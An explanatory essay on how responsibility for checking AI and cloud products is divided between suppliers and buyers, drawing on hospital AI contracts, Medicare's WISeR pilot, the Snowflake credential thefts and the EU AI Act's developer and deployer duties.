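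Monitoring is often a job for the supplier, if it has access to the scores. The supplier can write one program that counts alerts and missing laboratory results for every customer, whereas 200 hospitals would each have to write their own. The contract still has to name the person who receives the figures and specify what level requires a response.

When a patient is harmed, the hospital needs to know what score the model gave and which version was running. If the supplier deletes its logs after 30 days, a hospital that begins its review two months later may never find out whether the alert failed. The supplier's incident support should therefore include keeping the logs and providing someone who can interpret them.

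An indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other side's losses, pays for failures but doesn't necessarily lead anyone to look for them. In the earlier example, a £50,000 check prevents £100,000 of expected harm. If the supplier covers every claim, the hospital saves nothing by paying for the check. The supplier then has a good reason to pay for it, but can't do the check unless the hospital gives it access to the data, so an indemnity without that access could leave the product unchecked.

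Suppliers' standard terms often shift the loss to the deployer by capping what the supplier pays. If the cap is one year's fees of £40,000, a hospital facing a £10m claim must pay the remaining £9.96m. The hospital then has a strong reason to look for faults but may have no way to do so.

A right to end the contract is little use if the alert is one feature of the hospital's record system, because the hospital won't replace the whole system over one bad alert. A right to switch off the alert alone and stop paying for it would be more useful, and would give the supplier some reason to fix a fault that a small customer reports.

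### Why small buyers get standard terms

Few small hospitals will get all of this, because negotiation has a fixed cost. Suppose special terms take £15,000 worth of a lawyer's and a clinician's time. That is trivial for a £5m contract but three-quarters of the first year's price for a £20,000 tool. The supplier has similar costs, and it must then check a separate set of promises each time it updates the product. It may accept this for a customer it fears losing, but it will rarely be that worried about losing a 20-bed hospital.

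Standard terms can still be good. If a university hospital negotiates the right to see results for every test site, the supplier may find it easier to offer it to all its customers. But large hospitals negotiate for their own needs. One with its own statisticians may want raw data and care little whether the supplier does the monitoring, even though supplier monitoring is probably the term a small hospital needs most.

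ONC also expects HTI-5 to help buyers by making certification cheaper, which it argues will bring in more competitors and give healthcare providers more choice (*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). That could help a new clinic choosing its first record system. It would do less for a hospital that already has one, since the cost of switching would remain.

Hospitals can share the cost of negotiation by buying together, as many US hospitals already do for drugs and supplies. If 50 hospitals split the £15,000, each pays £300, and the supplier risks losing 50 sales instead of one. The group could also employ someone to read the test results, which might help its members more than any contract clause. The group has the most bargaining power before its members have bought anything. Fifty hospitals that already use Epic could hardly threaten to leave together, but they could jointly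 refuse an optional AI tool.

Model clauses make contracts easier to draft, even for a buyer acting alone. The EU has a set for public bodies that buy AI, updated in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. In the full version, the supplier agrees to manage risks, document the system, keep logs and allow audits. A council can attach this text to its main contract without working out what to ask for. If many councils use the same text, suppliers can prepare for it once, which makes refusal harder to justify.

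The clauses are voluntary, however, so a supplier with little competition can refuse them. They also leave out payment, intellectual property and liability, so a small council has to negotiate any indemnity itself or accept what the supplier offers. A council cannot use a right to audit to find faults if it has nobody to do the audit.

### A large buyer that checks its suppliers

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, has far more bargaining power than any hospital. In a pilot called WISeR, it uses six AI companies in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments before paying for them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of the pilot through a lawsuit and released a second set in October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, the records show that Medicare's managers sent compliance demands to four of the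 six companies in the first three months, over late decisions, apparently inaccurate denials and an online portal that was not ready at launch.

Two of these problems take little technical skill to find. Anyone with a list of dates can identify a late decision, and doctors will complain about a portal that does not work. Inaccurate denials are harder to find because someone with clinical knowledge has to review the cases again. Medicare could also compare six companies doing the same job, while a hospital with one sepsis alert has nothing to compare it with.

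In Texas, the software reportedly approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the total to 84%. The clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the software had not (22 of every 38). This shows how much the outcome depended on human review, but it is not necessarily an error rate, since software that passes doubtful cases to a person will often pass on requests that deserve approval. The figures do not show how many requests the software approved wrongly.

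The contracts may have made checking more necessary. The companies earn part of their pay from the money saved by denials, so they can profit from refusing treatment a patient should have had. Any buyer that pays a supplier this way needs to review individual decisions, but a small insurer might agree to the same terms without being able to do so.

Medicare did not announce the compliance demands, so another buyer considering the same companies' software could not have learned of the problems until the records came out, even though the public had already paid for the checking.

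## What cloud security shows about shared responsibility

A contract can settle who must look for faults, but a small buyer may have nobody to do it. Cloud providers, which rent out storage, computing power and software over the internet, have faced this problem for years because many of the thousands of customers using the same service have no security specialist. The industry responded by dividing the work under a model known as shared responsibility, in which the provider secures the platform and each customer secures its own accounts, settings and data.

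### Where the line falls

The division of security work between provider and customer depends on the type of service. A customer that rents a bare server has to install and update nearly everything that runs on it. A hospital that buys finished patient-records software, hosted by the supplier, mainly has to manage who can log in and what they can do.

| Task | Rented server | Managed platform | Finished software |
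|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the buildings and hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Update the operating system | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Secure the application | Customer | Customer | Provider |
| Manage accounts and access settings | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Decide what data goes in and who may see it | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, divides responsibility for finished software in much the same way. It also expects the provider to design a secure platform, with strong password rules and prompts that steer customers towards safer logins. Login security therefore depends on both sides, because the provider decides which protections exist and whether they are on by default, and the customer decides whether to use them.

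A small council that moves from its own servers to ready-made cloud software no longer has to update an operating system, but it still has to close the accounts of people who leave. Tasks like this take little skill, but someone has to remember to do them.

### The Snowflake thefts

Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies. In 2024 thieves logged in to its customers' accounts with stolen passwords, copied the data and demanded money. The accounts they entered did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code from the user's phone.

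*M-Trends 2025* (2025), a report by the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, traces most of the passwords to infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords and other data from an infected computer. Criminals sell and share the stolen data, and a buyer can search it for logins to a particular service. The infected computers belonged to customers' employees and contractors, and in several cases a contractor had also used the machine for games and pirated software. The oldest password the thieves used came from an infection in November 2020 and still worked more than three years later. Mandiant found nothing particularly novel or sophisticated in the method.

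Mandiant and Snowflake notified about 165 organisations that, according to iTnews' *Mandiant finds "significant volume" of data stolen from Snowflake environments*, "may have been exposed". Two years later, one of the thieves pleaded guilty. The U.S. Justice Department's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider* puts the number of customers whose data was compromised at 165 or more, and the victim companies' losses at over $9.5 million, or roughly $58,000 each on average. That figure excludes any losses to the companies' own customers, who numbered at least 100 million. The department did not name the provider, but KrebsOnSecurity (2026) identified it as Snowflake.

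The evidence that the platform itself was sound is fairly strong. SecurityWeek reported that Mandiant traced every incident it handled to compromised customer credentials. Snowflake said that neither Mandiant nor CrowdStrike, a second security firm, had found signs of a vulnerability, misconfiguration or breach of its platform. Both firms were supporting Snowflake's own investigation, but the guilty plea also describes stolen logins. The thieves did get into a former Snowflake employee's demonstration account, which held no sensitive data and also lacked a second factor.

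On a strict reading of shared responsibility, the customers failed because they had left old passwords in use and had not added a second factor. But Snowflake had made it awkward for administrators to require one. Tenable's *1.4 Ensure multi-factor authentication (MFA) is turned on for all human users* reproduces an earlier version of a standard security checklist, which told users to enrol individually. Snowflake gave administrators a setting to require MFA across a whole account only in July 2024, after the thefts. During the dispute over blame, CIO Dive quoted an expert who said that most suppliers of business software already let administrators enforce a second factor.

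Customers had other defences. They could route logins through their own identity system and require a second factor there, or accept connections only from trusted network addresses. A bank's security team would know how to set up either defence, but a firm with one IT worker might not know that it needed one.

The thefts fit the pattern of a repeated local fault. Each customer had its own leaked passwords, but they all lacked the same login protection because it was off by default. Before the thefts, Snowflake had said its guiding principle was to minimize customers' obligations through automation and secure defaults, and the login was an obvious place to apply that principle.

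Snowflake could also have looked for the leaked passwords itself. Its analysis with Mandiant found that for at least 79.7% of the accounts the thieves used, credentials had been exposed before, TechTarget reported. A provider can search criminals' collections of stolen credentials once for all its customers, and Snowflake has since introduced a feature that disables leaked passwords. Snowflake might not have found all of the exposed passwords in time, because investigators working backwards from a theft know which ones to look for.

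### From advice to requirement

In early June 2024, Snowflake advised customers to turn on multi-factor authentication. Over the next two years, its policy moved from advice to an option, then to a default for new customers, and finally to a requirement, but each step left out some accounts.

| Date | What changed | Who could still use only a password |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Administrators could require a second factor for a whole account | Users whose administrators did nothing |
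| October 2024 | People in new accounts had to have one by default | People in existing and trial accounts; automated logins |
| September 2025 to January 2026 | Everyone using a password on the main web interface needed one | People logging in through reporting tools; older automated logins |
| May to July 2026 | All newly created users needed strong authentication | Existing users of reporting tools; existing automated logins |
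| August to October 2026 | All users needed strong authentication | Trial accounts and "reader" accounts |

The last three rows follow the timetable in Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins*, which sets a separate enforcement date for each account.

Snowflake's first step was to prompt users who had no second authentication factor, but they could dismiss the message for three days at a time. It also gave administrators a free scanner that listed these users, which helps customers that have someone to read the list.

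The October 2024 default was much stronger, but Snowflake applied it only to new accounts, so it would not have protected the customers whose data had already been stolen. Any supplier that improves its default settings has this problem, because the customers most at risk may be those that set up the product years ago and have not reviewed their settings since.

Extending the rule to existing customers took longer than planned. In December 2024 Snowflake said it would block password-only logins by November 2025. By May 2025 it had exempted logins from reporting tools until March 2026 (Snowflake, 2025). In October 2025, citing customer feedback about the complexity of the original timetable, it moved the final deadline to October 2026, more than two years after the thefts became public.

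Much of the difficulty comes from automated logins. A program that copies sales figures into Snowflake every night cannot read a code from a phone, so someone has to find the program and give it a different kind of credential. Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication Hub* (2026) says that enforcement "may not be as simple as flipping a switch" for large accounts, and offers a way to request more time.

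Keboola's *Action Required* (2026) describes the problem from a customer's side. Keboola, which sells data-processing software that runs on Snowflake, warned its own customers that any job still using a password would start to fail. It scheduled the change for September instead of August so that nothing would break while their staff were on holiday. It also warned that it could not fix every dependency itself, because some are invisible from outside.

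A provider's fix can therefore create work for its customers, including those that thieves never targeted. But customers would have had to do most of that work anyway to protect themselves. Snowflake made them do it by a deadline and gave them tools that helped them find what needed to be done.

Snowflake also renamed its policy "shared destiny" and now promises a more active role in securing customers' accounts. In its March 2025 annual filing, however, it still told investors that customers are responsible for using and configuring the platform (Snowflake, 2025). The company seems to have expanded its help to customers more than its obligations to them.

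### What the new defaults achieved

It is hard to say how much any of this reduced theft. Snowflake's *What's New in Security* reports a "significant increase" in customers using a second factor but gives no percentage. It also reports fivefold growth in customers using the company's security dashboard, but that figure doesn't show how many act on the warnings they see.

The evidence about the second factor itself is better. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer, Romero and colleagues, all at Microsoft, estimated that a second factor cut the risk of compromise for the company's business accounts by 99.2% overall, and by 98.6% for accounts whose passwords had leaked, as had happened to Snowflake's customers. Users who choose a second factor may be more careful in other ways, which could explain part of the difference, but is unlikely to explain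 all of an effect this large.

Suppose 1,000 accounts have leaked passwords and 30% of them have a second factor (the coverage figures are invented). If the second factor stops 98.6% of attacks, about 704 accounts remain open to a thief. Raising coverage to 95% leaves about 63. Even a weaker second factor that stopped only 90% of attacks would leave 100 accounts open if everyone had it. A provider would therefore protect many more accounts by putting an ordinary second factor on all of them than by offering an excellent one to the customers who ask.

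In October 2019 Microsoft began switching on its "security defaults" package, which includes multi-factor authentication, for new business customers, and in 2022 it began extending the package to older ones. Microsoft said organisations using it suffered 80% less compromise than its customers as a whole. This is the supplier's own comparison between different groups of customers, not a before-and-after measurement. New organisations may have fewer forgotten accounts and less old software, which would make them safer even without the package.

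Amazon's customers kept exposing private files by leaving storage areas, which Amazon calls buckets, open to the internet. To prevent this, Amazon introduced a way to block public access in 2018 and made it the default for new buckets in April 2023. The monitoring company Datadog reported that the share of buckets with a block rose from 73% in 2023 to 79% in 2024, while the share that anyone could open stayed at about 1.5%.

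Datadog's figures come from its own customers, and both date from after the change, so they show how far it spread but not its full effect. But they suggest that, in the short term at least, the default mainly protected buckets that nobody would have left open anyway. Some open buckets are meant to be public because they hold websites or published data. A count of buckets open by mistake would be more useful, but outsiders can't easily identify them.

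Attackers also adapt. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* attributes 83% of compromises in the second half of 2025 to stolen or misused identities. Attackers phoned staff to trick them and stole the access tokens that let one piece of software log in to another. The figure is a share of compromises, so it cannot show whether the total rose or fell, but it suggests that suppliers will have to keep revising their defaults.

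### Whose fault, and who could prevent it

In *Is the Cloud Secure?* (2019), the research company Gartner predicted that 99% of cloud security failures up to 2025 would be the customer's fault. An earlier version of the forecast put the share at 95% up to 2020. People who sell cloud services often quote the 99% figure. Both figures are forecasts, though people often repeat the prediction as if it were a count of actual failures.

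Even a real count would depend on what the counter treated as one failure. The Snowflake thefts could count as 165 failures by customers or as one badly chosen default. An intrusion through the provider's own systems might count as one failure, however many customers it reached. Counting 165 customer failures and one provider failure would put the customers' share at 99.4%, but that figure would help very little in deciding where to spend money on prevention.

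Fault also depends on who had agreed to do what. If the contract makes the customer responsible for its logins, a theft through a weak login is by definition the customer's fault. But the customer was not necessarily the party that could most easily have prevented it. Snowflake could build one policy for everyone, whereas each customer had to learn about the danger, find the setting and persuade its staff to enrol. Customers that had security teams and ignored the advice can fairly take some of the blame, but blaming those without security teams would not have given them the means to follow it.

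Customers can handle some faults better than the provider can. Snowflake can't know that a contractor's project ended last month, or that a junior analyst should not see payroll data. If a provider tried to decide who should have access, it would often lock out the wrong people.

### When the provider fails

Giving the provider more of the work makes the provider's mistakes more dangerous. In 2023 intruders linked to China obtained a signing key that Microsoft's systems used to confirm that logins were genuine. The key let them forge proof of a login and read email at US government agencies and other organisations. Multi-factor authentication did not stop them, because they never had to pass the login screen.

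In 2024, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that studied major security failures, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and had an inadequate security culture. The intruders read the mail of a limited number of people, but the key could have opened far more accounts. The Snowflake thieves, by contrast, needed a working password for each customer whose data they stole.

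The US State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion. It noticed unusual access to its mailboxes because it paid for more detailed logs and its staff had written a rule to search them. It told Microsoft, which could then protect other customers. Customers on cheaper plans did not have those logs, so a small council on one of those plans would have had no way to check its own mailboxes, even after the intrusion was in the news. Microsoft later made more of the logs available at no extra charge.

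This case supports both central defaults and local checks. Only Microsoft could protect the key, and a capable customer was the first to notice that it had not. If every customer had relied on Microsoft's assurances, the intruders might have kept access longer. Making the logs standard was an easy way to let more customers look for intrusions, though most small customers still have nobody to write the search rule.

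### One assessment for many agencies

The US government's Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) lets many agencies reuse one security assessment of a cloud provider. The requirements rise from low through moderate to high, depending on how much damage a breach would do. Without the programme, each agency would have to examine the same data centre and software itself, and a small agency might not be able to.

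An agency that reuses an assessment still has to decide whether the service is secure enough for its own data and authorise its own use. Somebody at the agency also has to carry out the security tasks listed in the provider's file as the customer's responsibility, such as setting up accounts, deciding who can see what and watching for suspicious logins.

Snowflake's page about the thefts lists FedRAMP authorisation at the moderate level for its government deployments, along with several commercial security certifications. Snowflake had reached the high level by March 2025. The certifications could all be accurate while customers lost data, because an assessor who examines the platform does not check each customer's list of users. They were therefore not proof of a buyer's own safety.

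FedRAMP would leave an even larger gap for an AI product. It concerns the security of the service, so a sepsis alert could meet every requirement and still miss most cases. A hospital would need separate evidence that the alert works.

### What carries over to AI

Suppliers of AI products could copy much of this. Like other software, their products have logins, logs and optional features, and the safe settings for these are largely the same everywhere.

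| Setting or property | Can the supplier make it safe for every hospital? | What the hospital still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Second login factor | Yes, by requiring it | Enrol staff and help those who lose a phone |
| Logs of scores and software versions | Yes, by keeping them at no extra charge | Give someone time to read them |
| A feature that writes text into patients' records | Yes, by leaving it off at first | Decide when staff are ready to check the text |
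| Alert cut-off | Partly, by sending no alerts until the hospital chooses one | Choose it |
| Accuracy on the hospital's own patients | No | Carry out a local validation, or have one done |

The last two rows show where the comparison stops applying. A second authentication factor protects a login equally well in Atlanta and Ann Arbor, but no single cut-off suited all four health systems in the sepsis study.

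Even settings that look purely technical can involve a clinical judgement. Leaving a risky feature off protects patients from its mistakes but also denies them its benefits. If the supplier ships a sepsis alert switched off, a hospital with no one to configure it may never turn it on. Whether that default is safe depends on how good the alert is and how well the nurses manage without it. Snowflake didn't have to weigh benefits and harms to patients in this way when it decided to require a code from a phone.

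Failures are also easier to see in security than in clinical software. The Snowflake thieves demanded money from their victims and advertised the stolen data for sale, so many companies learned of the breach. A hospital gets no such notice when its software misses a case of sepsis. Even with a public scandal putting pressure on Snowflake's customers, the change took more than two years. A supplier whose clinical product has a poor default may feel no pressure of that kind.

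However, partial coverage may be worth more in clinical AI than in cloud security, where defaults have to withstand deliberate attacks. Criminals can search millions of passwords for the few customers without protection, so a gap at 2% of sites can attract most of the attacks. A badly chosen alert cut-off harms patients only at the hospitals that have it, and no one is looking for those hospitals to exploit them.

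If a supplier followed Snowflake and set a deadline for every hospital to choose a cut-off for its sepsis alerts, it would need a plan for a 20-bed hospital that missed the deadline. When Snowflake blocks a password, a nightly job fails and somebody complains the next morning. But if sepsis alerts stop, staff may assume that no patient has triggered one. It would be safer for the supplier to apply a temporary cut-off from similar hospitals, tell the staff, and call them if the number of alerts looked wrong.

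## How the EU AI Act divides the work

Snowflake chose how much of its customers' work to take over. In the EU, the AI Act of 2024 will set much of this division by law for AI systems it classes as high-risk, with separate lists of duties for developers and deployers.

The Act classes some systems as high-risk because they form part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside examination under EU law. Others, known as stand-alone systems, are high-risk because of what people use them for. Annex III groups these uses into eight areas, including education, employment, public benefits and policing.

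The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act is therefore evidence of how legislators chose to divide the work and what they expected it to cost, but nobody can yet count the faults it catches.

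### What the developer must do

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended Act with the changes marked. Under Articles 9 to 15, the developer must look for foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level. It must test the system against metrics chosen in advance. It must also use data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and suited to the setting where customers will use the system, and examine that data for bias.

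A developer that trained a recruitment tool on applicants in large cities would therefore need some evidence that it works in rural areas before selling it there. But the duty concerns the kind of place where customers will use the tool, so the developer does not have to test it at each customer's office.

The Act requires the developer to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum. The developer must state the level in the instructions for use, along with the intended purpose, the known risks and the kind of input data the system needs. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give results for particular groups of people. US regulators decided in October 2026 to stop requiring similar information for predictive tools in hospitals.

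The developer also has to write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. It must design the system so that a person can interpret the output, override it and stop the system. When choosing safeguards, it has to consider the training and experience it can expect deployers to have. A company that sells to offices with a dozen staff should not rely on a safeguard that needs a statistician. This requirement could help thinly resourced deployers more than anything else in the Act if regulators enforce it seriously.

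After sale, the developer must collect and analyse performance data, including data from deployers, for as long as people use the system. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for this monitoring. Small sites may benefit little if developers can meet the duty with data from their largest customers.

### Who checks the developer

For most stand-alone systems, the developer carries out the conformity assessment itself, and no outsider has to examine the product before sale. The developer checks its own quality procedures and technical documents, signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the product and registers it in an EU database.

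| System | Who assesses it before sale | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Most stand-alone systems, such as those for jobs, education or benefits | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | An outside body, or the developer if it fully applies harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever assesses the product under existing law, often an outside body | 2 August 2028 |

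An outside body would normally examine a sepsis alert sold in Europe as part of its certification as a medical device. But a tool that ranks jobseekers could carry the same CE mark based only on its developer's signed declaration that it complies.

A developer assessing its own product needs criteria to measure it against. Harmonised standards, technical standards that the EU accepts as a way of complying with a law, should provide them. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. A quality management standard helps a company organise its testing but doesn't specify how accurate a candidate ranking should be.

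Developers also first decide whether their product is high-risk. A system in one of the eight areas can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. The developer must record its reasoning and register the system, and the authorities can request the assessment.

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed developers and deployers about this exemption and found that people describing the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk (*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The deployer's duties also depend on the classification, so one mistake by the developer can remove the checks on both. This makes a mistake more serious than it would be under a law that regulated only developers.

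### What the deployer must do

*Obligations of providers and deployers*, on the legal reference site Eduverse, reproduces the articles on both parties' duties. The deployer has to follow the instructions and put people with the necessary competence, training and authority in charge of oversight. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It has to keep any logs under its control for at least six months.

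The deployer must also monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and pass relevant information to the developer. If it has reason to think that the system poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and tell the developer and the authorities, though a deployer that never measures anything may never have reason to think so.

Nothing on this list directly requires local validation. The deployer has to measure the system's performance on its own data only if the instructions ask for it, so the developer largely decides how closely its customers check its product. A developer could help small customers, for example by telling them exactly what to count each month and which result should prompt a phone call, but a careless one could just write "monitor performance regularly" and leave an office with no statistician to work out what that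 means.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must also assess how their use of a stand-alone system could affect people's fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. This duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, except when the system is for critical infrastructure. It also applies to banks and insurers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life or health insurance. An ordinary private employer does not have to do this assessment for a recruitment tool. A public hospital would not need one for a sepsis alert regulated as a medical device, because the duty covers only stand-alone systems.

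In the assessment, the deployer describes how it will use the system, how often and for how long, who could be affected, and what harm they might suffer. It explains how people will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. It then sends the results to the national authority. Like an NHS safety case, the assessment does not require the deployer to measure the product's accuracy.

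The duty to do an assessment applies to the first use of a system, and the deployer must update the assessment when something in it changes. In "similar cases", the deployer may rely on an existing assessment, whether its own, the developer's or someone else's. Since July 2026, the Act has also allowed the deployer to include or refer to relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment.

Reuse could save a small office days of work, and the harms from a biased ranking are much the same everywhere. But a developer can't know how many caseworkers an office has or whether they read past the first page of results. If offices also copy the parts that cover these local details, as some NHS organisations did with their safety cases, more offices will have a document on file, but fewer will discover local faults while writing it.

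The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a standard questionnaire until 15 January 2027. Deployers will eventually be able to fill it in with an automated tool. The Commission also sought deployers to test the draft on their own systems, and promised to balance the types and sizes of organisation if too many applied. Small offices need to be in that trial, because an office without a legal department may struggle with a form that suits a ministry's lawyers. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a combined form from Catalonia for data protection and fundamental rights, is 64 pages long.

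### What data protection assessments suggest

Since 2018, EU law has required data protection impact assessments for uses of personal data that are likely to put people at high risk. They are the closest precedent for the new duty because the organisation using the data has to consider the possible harm before using it. Organisations do not have to publish these assessments or send most of them to a regulator, so there is no public count like the one for NHS safety cases.

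None of the developers or deployers FRA interviewed assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical problems, and legal or business risks, although some also looked for bias. This is indirect evidence that the existing duty may have made organisations assess the risks it names without leading them to consider other rights.

Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact* reports 38 interviews across five countries. They took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, before there was any official template. The interviews show that skills were scarce, but they are too few and too early to support a forecast of how many deployers will comply.

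In England, deployers must write a safety case, and about 22% of deployments have one. Compliance might be higher in the EU, because deployers there must send their assessment results to an authority, whereas no central body monitors the English duty. Public bodies in the EU must also register their use of high-risk systems. An authority could compare the register with the assessments it received and write to every office that had registered a system but sent no assessment. The authority would not find an office that had done neither unless it asked developers for their customer lists.

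Penalties may be a weak incentive. The Act's list of EU-wide fines covers breaches of the deployer's ordinary duties but not failure to carry out an impact assessment, so the penalty for skipping one depends on national law. Each country also decides to what extent it will fine its own public bodies.

### When a deployer becomes the developer

A deployer takes on all the developer's duties, possibly without realising it, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes that system high-risk. A contract can allocate the duties differently for the first of these.

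It is not yet clear what will count as a substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report from June, notes that the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on this and on responsibilities along the supply chain. The Act's definition excludes changes that the developer planned for in its original assessment. A developer could therefore let customers fit a model to their own records, as the four US health systems did with the sepsis alert, without making each of them a developer under the Act.

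Giving a system a new purpose is the bigger danger for small organisations, because general-purpose chatbots are easy to repurpose. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that creates an AI agent to sift CVs. If an employment office did this, it would need a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. Leaving the final decision to a person would not change this, since the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk.

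The original developer must normally help the new one. Since July 2026, the Act has specified that this help includes sharing documentation, known limitations and ways the system can fail, and giving access for testing. But the original developer owes none of this if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could put that statement in its terms, and an office that ignored it would take on all of a developer's duties without any right to the information needed to meet them.

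### Component suppliers and general-purpose models

A developer that buys a component, such as software that extracts job titles from CVs, must have a written agreement with the supplier. The agreement specifies the information, technical access and help the developer needs to meet its own duties. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. The July 2026 amendments added breaches of this duty to the Act's list of violations that carry fines.

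Makers of general-purpose models have duties of their own, which began to apply in August 2025. They must document the model, give companies that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Makers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Open-source models outside this group are exempt from some of the documentation.

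The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests to model makers three weeks later. But the model maker's information goes to the company that builds the product, and a deployer receives only what that company puts in its instructions. The model maker does not have to test whether its model ranks jobseekers fairly.

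### A candidate-ranking tool in a small employment office

Suppose a public employment office with 12 staff buys a tool that ranks jobseekers for each vacancy. The tool uses a language model from another company to read CVs. The Act classifies the tool as high-risk, and its developer can't use the exemption for preparatory tasks because that exemption excludes systems that profile people.

The developer tests the tool, assesses its own compliance and registers it. The office must confirm that the tool is in the EU database, because a public body may not use an unregistered one. The office also registers its own use, submits its impact assessment, names a competent person to oversee the rankings and tells jobseekers about the tool. No outside body examines the tool before sale, though the authorities can inspect it later.

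| Possible fault | Whose duties cover it | Is anyone clearly placed to find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool ranks women too low at every office | The developer's, through its bias checks | Yes, the developer |
| Caseworkers contact only the top five names | The office's, through oversight and the impact assessment | Yes, the office, if someone watches how they work |
| A new version of the language model changes the rankings | The developer's, with help from the model maker | The developer, if it hears about the change |
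| The tool misreads a vocational certificate common in the region | The developer's, if the problem was foreseeable | No |
| The tool ranks disabled jobseekers too low at this office only | The office's, through monitoring | No |
| A factory closes and the mix of applicants changes | Both, through monitoring | No |

The developer may never have seen the regional certificate. The office's duty on input data may not apply, because jobseekers write their own CVs. A caseworker who knew the certificate would notice the mistake at once when reading CVs near the bottom of the ranking, but the office bought the tool to avoid reading them.

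The office sees too few disabled jobseekers to check whether the tool is biased against them. If 30 people with a recorded disability use the office in a year and the tool shortlists five of them (17%), the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 34%. So even if the tool shortlists 30% of everyone else, the office cannot tell discrimination from chance. The July 2026 amendments let deployers use sensitive data to look for bias, under strict conditions, but don't require them to, and the permission doesn't make the sample any larger.

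After the factory closes, the office will know that its applicants have changed but will have no test of whether the rankings still make sense. The developer may have such a test but won't know that the factory has closed.

Jobseekers might uncover some of these faults themselves. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists their rights to complain to an authority and ask for an explanation of individual decisions. But a person who never hears about a vacancy is unlikely to know there is anything to complain about.

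The developer could close part of this gap by telling every office to read 20 low-ranked CVs each month. If the tool misreads one in ten of them, an office has an 88% chance of seeing at least one mistake each month. Deployers must follow the developer's instructions, so adding one sentence to them would create a legal duty for every customer.

### Systems already on the market

For many existing products, the new duties will start later or not at all. If a developer has lawfully sold one copy of a system before the starting date, it can keep selling the same type and model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. For example, a developer could keep selling a recruitment tool launched in November 2027 to private employers for years without a conformity assessment.

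Systems intended for public authorities must meet the high-risk duties by 2 August 2030. If the employment office bought its tool before December 2027, it could use the tool for more than two and a half years before those duties applied.

The exemption also gives a developer a reason to leave an old design alone, even when a significant change would correct a fault.

### What the work was expected to cost

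When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost a developer €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verifying compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500. The Commission estimated that human oversight would cost each deployer €5,000 to €8,000 a year in staff time.

If 200 offices bought the ranking tool, the developer would spend at most €14,500 on these items, while the offices together would spend €1m to €1.6m every year. A study for the Commission put the cost at €193,000 to €330,000 for a company that had to set up a quality management system from nothing, but even then the offices would bear most of the cost.

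These cost figures are forecasts and are probably too low. The deployers' figure leaves out the fundamental rights impact assessment, which was not in the 2021 proposal. In the 2026 amendments, legislators blamed late standards and slow preparations by national governments for a burden "heavier than expected". The developer's duties are also easier to enforce, because it must produce documents that an authority can request. A deployer can save several thousand euros a year by giving its overseer no time for the work, and nobody outside may notice.

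### Arguments for and against this division

Supporters can point out that the Act places most duties with the party best able to carry them out. Placing duties on both sides may also avoid the backfiring effect in Laufer and colleagues' model, which arose when only the company adapting the technology had to meet a minimum. Several of FRA's interviewees expected the Act to help them build better products and to stop competitors from cutting corners.

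There is also a practical reason to let developers assess their own stand-alone systems. The Act's preamble limits the role of professional certifiers, at least at first, because their experience is in product safety. An inexperienced certifier could cause months of delay and create a false sense of security.

Critics reply that many developers lack the skills that self-assessment requires. FRA found that many people in the field did not know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights, and it worries that developers will interpret the exemption for preparatory tasks too broadly. An outside examiner with a good set of test CVs could find a common fault, such as bias against women, before any office bought the tool. That seems a good reason to extend outside assessment to recruitment tools once suitable standards and certifiers exist.

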